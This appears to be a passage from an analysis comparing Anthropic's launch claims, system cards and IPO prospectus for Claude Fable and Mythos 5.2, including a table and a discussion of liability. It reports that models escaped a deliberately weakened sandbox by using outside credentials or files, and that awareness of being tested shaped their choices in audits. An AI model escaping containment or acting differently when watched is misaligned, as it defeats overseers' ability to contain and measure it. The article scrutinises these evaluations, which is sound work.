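Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two forms of one model, on 9 November, between the two amendments. The table compares what Anthropic said at that launch, in recent system cards and in the prospectus. The launch column draws on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had already published the September card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, when it filed. The figure from the November card comes from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and the prospectus's wording on safeguards comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

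| Subject | Launch, 9 November | System card | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing tests | The models voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their behaviour harder to predict | Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts (November) | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Dangerous behaviour by the model | Risk in high-stakes situations is low | Risk of catastrophic harm is "low rather than very low" (September) | AI could take harmful actions "independently and at scale" |
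| AI that speeds up AI research | The models helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" | Acceleration is "in line with current trends" (September) | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| Safeguards against misuse | As robust as before, with about 55% fewer blocked requests | No evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 (September) | No guarantee that safeguards are adequate, and people may get around them |

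Anthropic's wording for investors is stronger than its wording in the system card, most of all on AI research. In September it said in the card that nothing unusual was happening, and two months later it told investors that a dramatic acceleration might be close. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one finished model, which Anthropic judged to be well below the level of its human researchers, while the amendment draws on expectations for future models. Investors have more use for a forecast because they are funding those future models. Customers and regulators would want one too, but a system card contains little forecasting.

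A week after the amendment, Anthropic opened its launch post with examples of the same kind of ability. It wrote that the new model had helped with software work that would otherwise have been infeasible and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers would see these examples as reasons to buy, and an investor who had seen the amendment might also take them as signs that the threshold was near.

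On dangerous behaviour, the prospectus is more alarming than the September card but less informative. The card's rating of "low rather than very low" is a change for the worse. Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can compare this rating with the previous and next ones. The prospectus's warning that AI systems could act harmfully at scale was as true a year earlier and will probably be as true next year, so it doesn't show whether the risk has changed.

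The clearest gap in each document concerns evaluation awareness. The 43% comes from a procedure in which an investigator uses tools that reveal some of a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness makes the model behave.

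That gap affects one of the launch's best results. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may well have become more careful, but it may also have recognised more of the tasks as tests, and readers can't tell these explanations apart without the estimate that cheema asks for. Anthropic says more plainly in the prospectus that it may become worse at measuring alignment, but doesn't say how much worse in the quoted passage.

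Anthropic makes a weaker claim about its safeguards in the prospectus than it did at launch. At launch, it said they were as robust as the old ones, a comparison that outsiders could test. In the prospectus, it warns that they may fail, become outdated or be off by accident. This warning protects Anthropic if something goes wrong, but it doesn't help customers choose between Fable 5.2 and a competitor's model.

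### What liability adds

The State of AI argues that the filing matters because management is legally liable for the warnings it gives prospective shareholders in a prospectus. For years, Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little downside, and doing so helped distinguish it from its rivals. On this view, investors should take the warning in the prospectus more seriously than the same words in a blog post.

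The argument is stronger for some passages than for others. The unflattering ones are the most credible, such as Anthropic's admissions that it might lose the ability to measure its products' alignment and that it had missed jumps in capability. The amendment about accelerated research is also informative because Anthropic added it within a week of the first version, presumably after its lawyers or managers decided that investors needed to know. The broad warning about existential risk is less informative because any company in the industry could have written it, and leaving it out would have looked reckless after Amodei's public statements.

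Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found most of it repetitive boilerplate. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The 93 pages are consistent with his view, since a company can bury its most serious risk among dozens of ordinary ones.

Liability is also weakest for the worst outcomes. A court can make Anthropic compensate shareholders for a cyberattack that halves the share price. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares would then do no worse than its bonds. Even a catastrophe that humanity survived would mostly hurt people who owned no shares and couldn't sue under securities law. Investors therefore have little financial reason to ask for better estimates of such risks. The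 warnings don't seem to have deterred them, since they paid more than the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had set eight days earlier.

Readers can also check the company's other statements against the filing. On the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can quickly become confident that its systems are safe. Otherwise, it will have to accept the commercial harm it described to investors or break the promise.

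Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic has to update its risk factors when they change materially. Shareholders can also sue over a misleading launch post or system card that affected the share price, though they would have to prove the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic's securities lawyers therefore have a reason to read the next system card before its release. They may correct errors, but they may also replace a rating such as "low rather than very low" with a paragraph about what could happen.
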